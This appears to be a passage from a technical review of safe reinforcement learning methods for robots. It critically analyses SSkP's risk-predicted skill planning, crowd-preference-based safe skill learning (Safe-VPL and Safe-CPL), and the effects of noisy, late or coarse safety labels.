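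The same formula shows that positive-unlabelled learning does not solve the problem of the braking car. At 20 m/s, a car 21 metres from the obstacle cannot reach it within ten steps, so the decision to wait is never labelled unsafe. The numerator is therefore zero, and so is the predicted risk. The method can only help with decisions that sometimes, but not always, lead to a violation within ten steps. Even for those, an ordinary classifier that treated all unlabelled pairs as safe would rank the pairs in the same order, given unlimited data. Any advantage must therefore come from better performance on limited data, but Zhang and Guo did not compare their method with an ordinary classifier.

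### Which skill the label describes

A run ends at the first violation, so the states just before it have fewer than ten actions after them, which is too few for the encoder. Zhang and Guo therefore pair every recorded state with a skill drawn from the skill prior instead of the skill the demonstrator carried out.

The label records what happened after the demonstrator's own actions, but the skill paired with it is drawn at random and nobody ran it. Within any one state, the label is therefore unrelated to the skill, so the ratio in the formula above is the same for every skill. A predictor that fitted the demonstrations perfectly would learn which states are dangerous, but not which skill is safer in a given state.

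A real network might still rank the skills, but possibly for the wrong reason, because it can learn to associate danger with skills that are common in dangerous states. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for a driving planner in *SAFER: Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Dilemma*, which is unrelated to the SAFER of Slack and colleagues. Hard braking often occurs near danger, so a collision predictor trained on driving records can learn that braking makes a crash more likely. They add a penalty whenever the predictor rates a copy of a manoeuvre with harder braking as riskier than the original. SSkP has no similar correction. A robot about to fall may well make large movements to save itself, so SSkP's predictor could learn to rate those movements as risky.

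Useful information about individual skills becomes available once the agent starts practising. For each skill the agent runs, SSkP stores one pair with the skill it used and up to nine more that combine states passed along the way with skills drawn from the prior. Only about one new pair in ten therefore shows the result of choosing a particular skill.

### The planning loop

At each decision, the high-level policy proposes a normal distribution over skills, and the planner shifts it towards lower predicted risk.

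1. It draws 512 skills from the current distribution and computes the predicted risk of each.
2. It keeps the 64 with the lowest risk.
3. It fits a new normal distribution to those 64, with a separate mean and spread for each of the ten components.

After six rounds, the planner draws one skill from the final distribution. The decoder turns it into ten actions, which the robot carries out without replanning. The search uses the cross-entropy method, a standard way to optimise a function without its gradients.

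Reward affects the choice of skill only through the search's starting distribution. Soft actor-critic trains the high-level policy on the rewards from executed skills, with SPiRL's penalty for departing from the skill prior, so later searches start from more rewarding skills. But within a search, the planner ranks a skill with a predicted risk of 0.1 percent above one with 0.2 percent, even if the second would bring far more reward. FOCAL, by contrast, takes the most rewarding candidate among those its hazard critic accepts.

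Six rounds can move the search far from the policy's proposal. Suppose the proposal has the same spread in every component, and the predicted risk falls steadily in a direction that involves all ten components equally. The 64 lowest-risk skills in the first sample then lie on average about 1.6 standard deviations from the policy's mean. The refitted distribution is centred on those skills and is only about 4 percent narrower, so the next round moves almost as far again. After six rounds, the centre has moved about nine of the policy's original standard deviations, compared with about three for picking the best of 512 draws once. Real predictions won't fall steadily forever, so actual searches probably stop sooner, but SSkP doesn't limit how far they can move in the latent space. The search preserves the policy's proposal in directions that don't affect the predicted risk.

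### Results on four simulated robots

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated robots in MuJoCo: the four-legged Ant, Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and Humanoid. A violation occurs when Ant or Hopper topples over, or when the head of Cheetah or Humanoid hits the ground. Violations end the run and prevent the agent from earning further reward, so an agent trained only to maximize reward would also learn to avoid most of them. This makes the tests easier than tasks in which unsafe behaviour earns more reward.

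Each agent practised for one million steps, and the results are averages over five runs. There were three rival methods:

- SMBPO (Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization) learns a model of the robot's dynamics and penalises trajectories that the model predicts will be unsafe.
- Recovery RL learns a second policy from the demonstrations and switches to it when the robot seems to be in danger.
- CPQ (Constraints Penalized Q-learning) trains its policy on the demonstrations first, and penalises potentially unsafe choices.

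The table gives the average reward per step divided by the total number of violations in training, multiplied by 1,000, with the reported spread.

| Robot | SSkP | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 |
| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 |
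| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

SSkP has the highest ratio on three robots, but its lead over Recovery RL on Humanoid is only 0.01. SMBPO scores higher on Ant. If the spreads are standard deviations over five runs, none of these leads reaches two standard errors. The number of runs is also uncertain, because in the preprint Zhang and Guo (2025) report the same sixteen averages to two decimal places for only three runs, and two extra runs would almost certainly have changed them.

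The ratio also combines two quantities that a user may want to know separately. An agent that earns 2 points per step with 100 violations scores 20, and so does one that earns 1 point per step with 50 violations. On Ant, SMBPO got its high score even though Zhang and Guo say it failed to learn a good policy, so it must have had few violations.

The separate reward and violation curves suggest that SSkP's advantage lies more in reward than in safety. When Zhang and Guo plot reward against violations, they report much higher rewards for SSkP than for Recovery RL on all four robots. In their supplementary comparison over time, however, they describe SSkP's rewards on Cheetah as comparable to those of Recovery RL and SMBPO. They describe its violations on Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid as comparable to those of the second-best rival, excluding CPQ, which had the fewest violations of all but learned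 too little to be useful.

SSkP's violation counts also leave out any falls during the training that produced its demonstrations. The demonstrations were 100,000 steps recorded from an SMBPO agent that had trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as any agent in the comparison. Zhang and Guo say that CPQ and Recovery RL used the demonstrations too, but they don't say this of SMBPO, so the comparison with SMBPO probably favours SSkP somewhat.

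### The ablations

Zhang and Guo ran two ablations on Ant and Hopper. One replaced the search with "naive planning", which draws 512 skills from the policy once and runs the one with the lowest predicted risk. The other removed the risk predictor and ran whatever skill the policy chose. The full system earned substantially more reward than naive planning with fewer violations, and naive planning clearly outperformed the version without a predictor. On Hopper, naive planning briefly improved faster than the full system, then declined.

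These curves are based on real falls, so they are the best evidence that the predictor is useful. They are weaker evidence that repeated refitting helps, because naive planning and the full system also differ in how they choose a skill. Naive planning always runs the skill with the most extreme prediction, so one large error can determine the choice. The full system draws from a distribution fitted to 64 skills, so individual errors partly average out. A version that refitted the distribution once and then drew from it would have shown how much the other five rounds contribute.

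In other settings, one round of sampling can be better than several. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the cross-entropy method to choose skills that would take an agent to a goal, with a learned model predicting where each skill led. On a simulated navigation task with goals 80 steps away, taking the best candidate from one round of sampling succeeded 94 percent of the time, against 69 percent when the planner repeatedly refitted its sampling distribution. They prove a limit on the model's average error for the first candidates, which resemble the skills in its training data, but the limit no longer applies directly after refitting. The experiment measured success in reaching goals, not safety.

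### Falling predictions and real falls

To show that planning improves safety, Zhang and Guo recorded the predicted risk at every 100th planning decision. The predicted risk fell over the six rounds on all four robots. It levelled off at a low value within four rounds on Ant and Cheetah, and took more rounds to do so on Hopper. On Humanoid, it still fell substantially.

This result shows that the search lowers the quantity the planner is minimising, but a predictor trained on random labels could produce a similar curve. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that satisfying a condition on predicted cost does not prove that the prediction was correct. A more informative test would group the executed skills by predicted risk and count how often the robot fell in each group. Zhang and Guo do not report this comparison or the predictor's accuracy on held-out data.

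Choosing the lowest prediction also favours skills whose risk the predictor underestimates. Suppose 512 skills all have a true risk of 5 percent, and the predictor's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the 512 predictions will be about 2 percent on average, but the skill the planner chooses will still have a true risk of 5 percent.

Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, known as the optimizer's curse. Even if a model is right on average about every candidate, it is on average too optimistic about the one the planner selects, by at least the expected loss from not selecting the best candidate. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that errors harm a planner that picks the lowest predicted cost in this way only when the model underestimates the cost of the planner's choice.

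The problem is worse for candidate skills unlike those in the data. Keswani and colleagues restrict their hazard critic to recorded actions during training because minimising over all actions underestimates the hazard. SSkP's planner minimises predicted risk over a continuous space of skills at every decision, and only its starting point and the number of rounds keep it near the data.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the damage from searching against a learned model's predictions, although their models predicted reward rather than risk. Their planner started from a policy that imitated demonstrations and looked for actions with a higher predicted reward. In a simulated drawer-opening task, a model trained on 300 human comparisons matched 97 percent of held-out judgements. The imitation policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but the planner opened it in none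 of 20 when it searched hard for higher predicted reward.

Another of their models, trained on 500 synthetic labels, had a held-out accuracy of 88 percent, yet its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true return among the plans the planner considered. Good accuracy on recorded data would therefore not have shown that SSkP's predictor was safe to use in search. On a window-opening task, though, search improved the true return however many labels the model had.

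### Learning from the falls

SSkP partly remedies this by continuing to train the risk predictor during practice. If the planner picks a skill whose risk was underestimated and the robot falls, the state-skill pair joins the unsafe set, and the next update raises the predicted risk of that skill and similar ones. The new examples come from the states and skills that the planner reaches, where the predictor's errors matter most.

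The drawer experiments support this approach. When Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on the planner's own trajectories, hard search opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 when all the labels came from earlier recordings. Qu and colleagues found that updating their whole model during driving, including the collision predictor, made every type of collision rarer.

In SSkP, however, the examples that correct an underestimated risk are real violations. On a physical humanoid, each violation could break something, and SSkP, unlike SAFER, has to detect it. Overestimates are harder to correct because the planner avoids the skills involved and so seldom collects evidence that they are safe. As a result, the agent may never discover that a useful skill is safe.

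Another approach is to make the predictor deliberately pessimistic from the start, which can reduce the number of violations needed to correct it. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes an agent that learns a cautious estimate of the probability of failure and uses it to constrain both its policy and its learning. The probability of failure provably stays bounded throughout training, but some failures still occurred in the experiments even when the permitted probability was set to zero, mainly because the estimate was inaccurate early on.

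SSkP's experiments do not test transfer, because each robot practises the task that the demonstrator had already learned. Its risk predictor may transfer better than a cost-to-go critic, because the chance of falling during a fixed sequence of ten actions depends on the robot, its surroundings and the starting state, but not on the reward or on what the policy does afterwards. A predictor trained on skills that the robot had run could therefore remain valid for a new task in familiar states. An experiment could test this by keeping the predictor, changing the reward, and counting the falls before any online updates.

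## Learning safe skills from human preferences

SAFER, LSPC, FOCAL and SSkP all need records of which steps broke a safety rule or of each step's safety cost. A simulator can detect contact with a container automatically, but a rule against aggressive driving is harder to write down, even though most people can recognise aggressive driving. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) therefore introduces Safe Crowd Preference-based RL, which learns skills from comparisons. An annotator looks at two short trajectory segments and picks the better one. Annotators may want the agent to do different things, and the system is never told what any of them wants, but Lin and Brown assume that they all dislike unsafe actions.

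### What a comparison reveals

The method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of how people choose between two options. The probability that an annotator prefers segment τ¹ to segment τ² is

exp( βu(τ¹) ) / ( exp( βu(τ¹) ) + exp( βu(τ²) ) ),

where u is the value of a segment to that annotator and β measures how reliably the annotator picks the more valuable one. With β = 1, the annotator picks a segment worth 1 point more than the other about 73 percent of the time, and one worth 10 points more about 99.995 percent of the time.

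In the simpler version of the model, u is the sum of the annotator's rewards over the segment. Lin and Brown split the reward of annotator h into a personal part and a shared part:

r(s, a, h) = r_user(s, a, h) + r_share(s, a).

The shared part is −K if the action is unsafe and 0 otherwise. In Reach, one of the simulated tasks, a ball moves around a square map with six hazardous regions, and each annotator wants it to go to a particular corner. When two safe segments head for different corners, the annotator's choice reveals their goal. When only one of the segments crosses a hazard, every annotator should choose the other, as long as K is large enough.

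A comparison gives little information about how bad a hazard is, because a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 1,000 both lead to near-certain rejection. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that the Bradley–Terry model fails to capture the asymmetric, heavy-tailed costs typical of safety problems. Lin and Brown's experiments avoid this difficulty because every violation has the same penalty. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) instead ask about safety separately, with annotators marking segments as safe or unsafe in addition to comparing them.

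### One reward for the whole crowd

The obvious way to use the comparisons is to fit a single reward r̂ to all of them and add it to the reward for the new task:

(1 − ω) r_new + ω r̂,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Lin and Brown call this reward combination.

Their Theorem 4.2 shows that r̂ captures the shared aversion under certain conditions. If the penalty K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward in absolute value, where L is the number of steps, then with unlimited data r̂ ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. Suppose L is 50 and personal rewards lie between −1 and 1. At worst, an annotator's personal rewards total −50 for the safe trajectory and +50 for the unsafe one. The gap is 100, so K must exceed 100 for a single violation to put the safe trajectory ahead.

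Lin and Brown do not meet this condition in their experiments. They set K to 10, because larger values made it harder for their agents to explore, and used segments of 16 or 64 steps. In Run, a task in which a ball must move at a target speed without crossing two walls, the personal reward is at most 1 per step and segments have 64 steps, so the theorem requires K above 128. An annotator could therefore prefer a segment with one violation to a safe segment at the wrong speed. But personal rewards in Run are never negative, so seven unsafe steps outweigh any possible advantage in personal reward.

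The combined reward can favour unsafe behaviour even if the ranking is correct. Suppose crossing a hazard lowers the total of r̂ by 2 points but earns 5 points on the new task. The agent then gains by crossing unless ω, the weight on r̂, is above about 0.71. To find a suitable weight, a designer would have to try several values and count the safety violations under each, which requires the safety signal that the comparisons were meant to replace.

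The learned reward also includes the annotators' goals. With unlimited data, it ranks trajectories by their Borda count, which is how often annotators prefer each one to the others, averaged over everyone's comparisons. If most comparisons come from people who want the ball to stand still, standing still gets a high reward, and the agent carries that preference into a new task that requires speed.

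Theorem 4.3 states when one group's preferences determine the entire ranking. It is enough for the group's share of the data to exceed

( T − 1 ) / ( N + T ),

where T is the number of trajectories. To find N, take each pair of trajectories that annotators disagree about and count how many others the group ranks between them. N is the smallest of these counts. If T is 101 and some disputed pair has nothing between it, the threshold is 99 percent, which few groups would reach. A tighter version in the appendix applies when no two trajectories have equal value. For two groups with exactly opposite preferences among equally safe trajectories, it gives a threshold of one half, so a bare majority imposes its goal.

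Lin and Brown tested this on Run and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. One group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the other. In Run, the majority preferred a speed of 0 and the minority a speed of 5. The learned reward was higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones, as Theorem 4.2 predicts, but it also favoured the majority's speed. The same happened in HalfCheetah, where the groups disagreed about direction.

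One remedy would be to isolate the shared part and transfer only that. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer shared constraints and individual preferences from demonstrations by experts with different objectives. For language tasks, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, learn traits common to several groups' preferences. Lin and Brown consider the shared and individual parts hard to separate, so they learn behaviours that satisfy both a personal goal and the shared aversion, then let a new policy choose among them.

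### A latent vector for each set of preferences

The first stage builds on an earlier method called Variational Preference Learning (VPL). An encoder receives 16 comparisons made by the same annotator and outputs a distribution over latent vectors z with four components. A second network predicts the reward r(s, a, z). Training maximises

E[ Σ log P(y | τ¹, τ², z) ] − KL( q(z | D) ‖ p(z) ),

where D is the set of comparisons, y is the annotator's choice in each, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability computed with the predicted reward. This is the variational autoencoder objective with predicted choices in place of reconstructed movements. The system must know which comparisons belong together, but not who made them or why.

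Safety became much worse when Lin and Brown grouped the comparisons into smaller sets while keeping the total number fixed. They suggest that z then starts to describe particular trajectories instead of a person's general preferences. If a small set includes a comparison between two unsafe segments, the annotator prefers the less dangerous one, which can then look like something they want. A larger set is more likely to also include a comparison between that segment and a safe one.

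The two variants differ in how they train the decoder. Safe-VPL samples latent vectors from the prior and trains the decoder to maximise the corresponding predicted rewards, using implicit Q-learning on a separate set of recorded trajectories. Safe-CPL uses contrastive preference learning, which needs only the segments that annotators compared. It replaces the predicted reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with

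α log π(a | s, z),

where α is a scaling constant and later steps count for less. Training therefore makes the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones.

Safe-CPL also assumes that annotators judge segments by regret, or how far each action falls short of the best one available. In Reach, the ball earns a reward only near its target, so a segment in which it heads straight for the target but ends before it gets near earns no reward, yet has low regret. Training the encoder and the policy together proved unstable, so Lin and Brown first train the encoder with a reward model, then discard that model and train the policy with the encoder fixed.

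The second stage freezes the decoder and trains a high-level policy on the new task's reward alone. The policy can choose a different latent vector at every step. A tanh function keeps each component within three standard deviations of the prior's mean, and a penalty discourages vectors that are improbable under the prior. The hard limit excludes little, since about 99 percent of draws from a four-dimensional normal distribution fall inside it. The penalty restricts the policy more. Raising the penalty's weight made behaviour safer but reduced task performance, while lowering it improved performance with only a mild loss of safety.

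Assuming that any sequence of safe skills is also safe, Lin and Brown prove that the resulting policy is safe if every skill is optimal for its learned utility. For imperfect skills, they bound the expected number of violations by mδ/K, where m is the number of skills used in sequence and δ is the largest shortfall of any skill from its optimum. The proof of this bound omits the personal reward that a violation can bring. For example, if K = 10 and a skill gains 8 points by crossing a hazard once, it falls 2 points short of a safe skill that gains nothing. The bound is then 0.2 violations, although one has occurred.

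### Results on new goals

The annotators in the experiments were formulas that computed each choice from known rewards. Lin and Brown used six simulated tasks, and in five of them the high-level policy had to learn goals that no annotator had held:

- In Reach, annotators wanted the ball in one of the four corners, and the new targets could be anywhere on the map.
- In Run and Circle, annotators wanted either the lowest or the highest speed, and the new tasks required speeds in between. The ball also had to stay within walls.
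- In Ant and Swimmer, annotators wanted the robot to move in one of four directions without exceeding a speed limit. The new tasks used 40 directions, including the original four.
- In HalfCheetah, both the annotators and the new tasks used forward and backward motion, so there was no new goal.

This does test transfer, although the robot and type of hazard stay the same and the new goals mostly lie between the annotators' goals. The main experiment was offline, so the high-level policy learned only from recordings scored with the new reward.

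The comparison includes an oracle that knows the true safety penalty and a task-only agent that ignores safety. Another baseline, safety-only preferences, adds a reward learned from annotators who judge only safety. Each cell below gives the reward followed by the safety cost, averaged over three training runs. A reward of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the oracle, while a cost of 1 matches the task-only agent.

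| Task | Task-only | Safety-only preferences | Reward combination, ω = 0.5 | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.04 / 1.000 | 0.98 / 0.024 | 0.83 / 0.101 | 0.98 / 0.166 | 0.98 / 0.069 |
| Run | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.99 / 0.000 | 1.00 / 0.000 | 0.95 / 0.000 | 0.97 / 0.000 |
| Circle | 1.27 / 1.000 | 1.04 / 0.000 | 1.09 / 0.000 | 0.90 / 0.000 | 0.91 / 0.000 |
| Ant | 1.23 / 1.000 | 0.98 / 0.007 | 0.77 / 0.078 | 0.90 / 0.001 | 0.76 / 0.007 |
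| Swimmer | 2.39 / 1.000 | 1.34 / 0.014 | 0.83 / 0.000 | 0.88 / 0.001 | 0.99 / 0.005 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.85 / 1.000 | 0.93 / 0.014 | 0.44 / 0.107 | 0.96 / 0.004 | 0.92 / 0.018 |
| Average | 1.46 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 |

Both variants removed about 97 percent of the task-only agent's safety cost and kept more than 90 percent of the oracle's reward on average. Safety-only preferences did better still, which supports Lin and Brown's view that reward combination has trouble mainly because it mixes goals and safety. On Run and Circle, though, reward combination had no violations and earned more reward than either variant.

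Other agents can earn more reward than the oracle. On Swimmer, the safety-only baseline earned 34 percent more, with an average of only 0.4 violations. A low cost relative to the task-only agent can still mean a sizeable number of violations. Safe-CPL's cost of 0.018 on HalfCheetah corresponds to an average of 12.3 violations, because the task-only agent had 696. In Reach, Safe-VPL's cost was more than four times the oracle's.

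When the high-level policy was trained on the new tasks, Safe-VPL averaged a reward of 0.95 and Safe-CPL 0.93, both with a cost of 0.02. Over the first 500,000 steps, both learned much faster than the oracle, which was trained from scratch in this experiment.

These results depend on a lot of data. Each goal had 5,000 sets of 16 comparisons, or 320,000 comparisons for a task with four goals. At five seconds per comparison, people would need about 440 hours to make them all. The recordings came from agents that had trained first without the safety penalty and then with it, so they contained many violations as well as plenty of safe behaviour for every annotated goal.

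The simulated annotators also judged the same pairs of segments, which real ones would rarely do. When each group judged different pairs, Safe-VPL's average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03, while Safe-CPL's rose from 0.02 to 0.10. Lin and Brown describe Safe-CPL's fivefold increase as a slight loss of safety, which understates it. Safe-VPL had the advantage of extra recordings that annotators had not compared. When Lin and Brown restricted it to the compared segments, its reward fell to 0.88 and its cost rose to 0.04.

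### When one goal dominates the data

Lin and Brown repeated the experiments with ten times as many comparisons for one goal as for each of the others. The table gives average reward and cost in the offline setting. The figures for reward combination are averages over ten weights from 0.1 to 1.

| Data | Reward combination | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.07 / 0.35 | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.02 |
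| Imbalanced | 0.93 / 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.04 |

Averaging over all ten weights understates how well reward combination can perform, since a designer would choose the best weight. The results for individual tasks are more informative. With a weight of 0.1, reward combination had high safety costs on many tasks. With a weight of 0.9, it was safe on all of them but did well only on those that suited the majority. Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL had fairly even results across tasks. The largest deterioration was on HalfCheetah, where Safe-CPL's cost rose from 0.026 to 0.136 and varied widely between runs.

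This robustness depends on the encoder giving the minority its own region of the latent space. If the encoder fails to separate the groups, every latent vector decodes to similar behaviour and the majority's goal dominates again. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can fail in this way on language data. The encoder could separate two types of user on a simple dataset about pets, but on a dataset with varied prompts and two or four types of preference, the users merged into a single cluster and the reward model did not use z. Kim and Kim say this happens because noisy text preferences are hard to compress and the reward model can predict most choices from the text alone.

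VPL can also be hard to train on control tasks. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that training ended on a simulated humanoid and a simulated kitchen because VPL's encoder output undefined numbers. Lin and Brown use six tasks with two or four clearly distinct goals each, and warn that performance may suffer with many more goals.

### Choosing between replies about pets

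Lin and Brown also ran a small test with language. The only prompt asked for a few words about a kind of pet, and the replies were about birds, dogs or cats. Some replies were harmless, such as a remark that dogs are our friends. Others had a harmful statement added, for example one encouraging animal abuse. The agent received numerical representations of two replies and selected one, rather than writing any text itself.

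The dataset had 5,000 comparisons from two simulated users. One user supplied 80 percent of the comparisons and ranked the three animals A-B-C, while the other ranked them C-B-A. Both always preferred a harmless reply to a harmful one. The new tasks rewarded the rankings B-A-C and C-A-B, regardless of harm. Here the frozen part was a reward model that compared the replies, and the high-level policy chose a latent vector for each pair.

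The task-only agent scored 0.95 for following the new ranking and chose a harmful reply in 24 percent of cases. Reward combination with a weight of 0.25 did almost the same, at 0.94 and 22 percent. With a weight of 0.75, it was safe but followed the new ranking poorly. Lin and Brown's method scored 0.75 for following the new ranking and never chose a harmful reply.

A perfectly safe agent could score at most about 0.75. Half of the test pairs contained a harmful reply. If that reply was about the higher-ranked animal half of the time, a safe agent had to give up the reward on a quarter of all pairs.

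The test suited the method well because the two users' rankings were exact opposites. For any two animals, one user's ranking matched the order the new task required, so the policy only had to select that user's preferences. If both users had ranked A above B, neither would have supplied the preference for B over A that the first task required. The experiment shows that the method can combine preferences over text, but it does not test whether a language model would write safe replies.

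### Annotators who accept a hazard

Suppose 10 percent of annotators would let the ball cut through a hazardous region to save time. A single reward fitted to all annotators would mostly reflect the preferences of the other 90 percent. Lin and Brown's encoder, if it works well, gives the tolerant group its own latent vectors, and the decoder learns to cut through the hazard when it receives them. The high-level policy is rewarded only for the task, so it will choose those vectors whenever the shortcut increases its reward. Separate vectors keep the majority's preferences from overriding a minority's goals, but they also preserve a minority's tolerance of danger.

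The latent limits would do little to prevent this. If the tolerant group occupies one end of a single latent component, its region starts about 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, well inside the limit of three. There, the penalty is about 0.8 times its weight, which was 0.01 in the online experiments. An annotator who failed to notice the hazard would have the same effect as one who accepted it, because both make the same choices.

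Lin and Brown acknowledge that a larger crowd is more likely to include people with inconsistent safety standards. They tested random errors by flipping some of the labels, which made safety worse but hardly changed task performance. Random errors are spread over all annotators and partly cancel out, but a group that consistently accepts one hazard gives the encoder a consistent pattern to learn. The experiments did not include such a group.

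Real people disagree about safety, at least when they rate text and other AI outputs. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that raters' cultural background helped explain their safety ratings in six datasets, even after accounting for factors such as age, gender and ethnicity. They divided raters into four broad cultural groups and estimated that roughly 10 percent of items would be judged unsafe by exactly one group. People may disagree less often about physical collisions, but they probably differ over how closely a car may pass a cyclist.

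In an appendix, Lin and Brown consider two weaker forms of consensus. In the first, unsafe acts have different costs, and annotators may agree only on avoiding the worst. The skills would then exclude a serious crash but could still include a light scrape that some annotators accept to reach their goals. In the second, annotators agree on the costs but tolerate different totals. If three annotators accept total costs of up to 0, 1 and 5, they all reject only totals above 5, so the most permissive annotator sets the limit. The policy can exceed even that limit if it switches between skills during a run.

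A hazard that is missing from the segments causes a different problem, because the annotators never have a chance to reject it. If no recorded ball rolls onto a patch of ice, the annotators' choices won't show that they think ice is dangerous, even if they all do. Theorem 4.2 avoids this problem by assuming unlimited comparisons, and Lin and Brown's recordings avoid it by including agents trained without any safety penalty.

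The shared part can also include dislikes unrelated to safety. If all annotators prefer smooth driving and no segment shows an emergency, every learned skill may avoid hard braking. The high-level policy would then have difficulty braking hard when a pedestrian steps into the road.

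## Wrong, late and missing safety labels

PyBullet can register every contact between the arm and the container, so SAFER's labels were probably close to perfect. On a physical robot, the labels might come from a person watching video or from a force sensor with a threshold, and both produce errors. Slack and colleagues warn that poor labels could harm the skills SAFER learns, but they do not estimate by how much.

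### A labeller who misses one violation in five

Suppose that 100,000 recorded steps, all from successful runs, include 2,000 unsafe ones. A labeller misses 20 percent of the unsafe steps and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. The labeller therefore flags 1,600 unsafe steps and 980 safe ones, so 38 percent of the 2,580 steps labelled unsafe are safe. The other 97,420 steps are labelled safe, but 400 of them, or 0.4 percent, are unsafe.

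The 38 percent looks worse, but the 0.4 percent does more harm. SAFER's contrastive objective raises the log-likelihood of safe examples and lowers that of unsafe ones, with a weight λ of at most 0.0001 on the unsafe term. Treat all the steps as if they came from one situation, and let G and U be the densities of the truly safe and truly unsafe actions. If the errors are random, the densities of the two labelled sets are

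P⁺ = 0.996 G + 0.004 U

P⁻ = 0.38 G + 0.62 U.

If a decoder is flexible enough to fit any distribution, its training depends on P⁺ − λP⁻. The false alarms lower the weight on safe actions by a negligible 0.00004. The missed violations add about 0.004 to the weight on unsafe actions, while the caught ones subtract only 0.00006, so training pushes the likelihood of unsafe actions up about 66 times as hard as it pushes it down.

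After perfect training, this decoder would produce an unsafe action on about 0.4 percent of random draws, compared with 2 percent in the recordings. The labels have therefore helped, but deleting the flagged steps and imitating the rest would have worked just as well. For the unsafe term to dominate at λ = 0.0001, the labeller could miss only about six of the 2,000 violations.

Real labelling errors are rarely random. If the camera cannot see the far side of the gripper, all 400 missed violations might be contacts on that side. The unsafe set would then contain no examples of such contacts, and the decoder would learn them as a normal part of a successful grasp. A cautious labeller might flag every step where the gripper passes within two millimetres of the wall without touching it. If those steps account for all 980 false alarms, the safe set contains no examples of close passes, and training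 makes them less likely, even though a close pass may be the only way to reach the object in a narrow container.

The frozen decoder carries both errors into the new task. The high-level policy learns only from the task reward, so it will choose a far-side scrape whenever that saves a step and will have trouble finding a close pass when the task requires one.

### Why the latent bound looks sound

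SAFER fits its latent bound to the same labels. If the decoder places every unflagged step inside the bound and every flagged step outside it, the measured share of unsafe actions inside is zero, but the true share is 0.4 percent. Testing on new recordings would not reveal the difference if the same labeller labelled the recordings. The exclusion of 980 safe steps would also be counted as a success.

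Random false alarms distort the measurement in the other direction. If they are spread evenly through the latent space, about 1 percent of the safe steps inside any bound are flagged as unsafe. No bound can then meet a ceiling of 0.5 percent on flagged steps, even if the centre of the space is perfectly safe.

A more careful labeller could recheck a random sample of the safe set, but the sample has to be large. The chance of finding none of the missed violations is about 66 percent with 100 steps and under 2 percent with 1,000.

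### Steps, segments and whole trajectories

Coarser labels require fewer judgements. If trajectories last 25 steps, labelling the 100,000 steps takes 100,000 judgements for single steps, 20,000 for five-step segments and 4,000 for whole trajectories. Some trajectory labels take almost no work, since a dented container shows that something went wrong during a run, though not when.

Suppose every label is correct, and the 2,000 unsafe steps come from 200 trajectories, each with one ten-step contact. Labels on five-step segments would flag about 2,800 steps, of which 29 percent are safe. Labels on whole trajectories would flag 5,000 steps, of which 60 percent are safe. If the unsafe steps were instead scattered at random, trajectory labels would flag about 1,590 trajectories, and 95 percent of their steps would be safe.

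Copying a trajectory's label onto all its steps therefore produces a worse unsafe set than the careless labeller did. But the safe set has no mislabelled steps, because an accepted trajectory contains no violation. By the arithmetic above, errors in the unsafe set should harm SAFER's objective less than a few hundred missed violations would, as long as enough accepted trajectories remain to learn from.

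Labels can come too late even when every step is labelled correctly. The braking car described earlier made its mistake 16 steps before the crash. Labelling the two seconds before the impact would cover the mistake, but also the correct full braking that followed. A cost-to-go critic can distinguish the mistake from the braking.

### Dividing one verdict among many steps

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a network to infer which steps caused a labeller to reject a run. The labeller looks at the run up to a checkpoint and judges only whether it is still acceptable. Once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

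The network reads the steps in order and gives each one a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable, and training fits this product to the labeller's verdicts. For example, a factor of 0.2 at step 30 lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.19. Steps that are also common in accepted runs get factors near 1, because lower factors would make the predictions for those runs worse.

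The cost of each step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so a factor of 0.2 gives a cost of about 1.6. A standard constrained algorithm can keep the expected total cost of a run below −log 0.9, or about 0.105, which ensures that the average predicted probability of acceptance is at least 90 percent. The real acceptance rate may be lower if the network's predictions are wrong.

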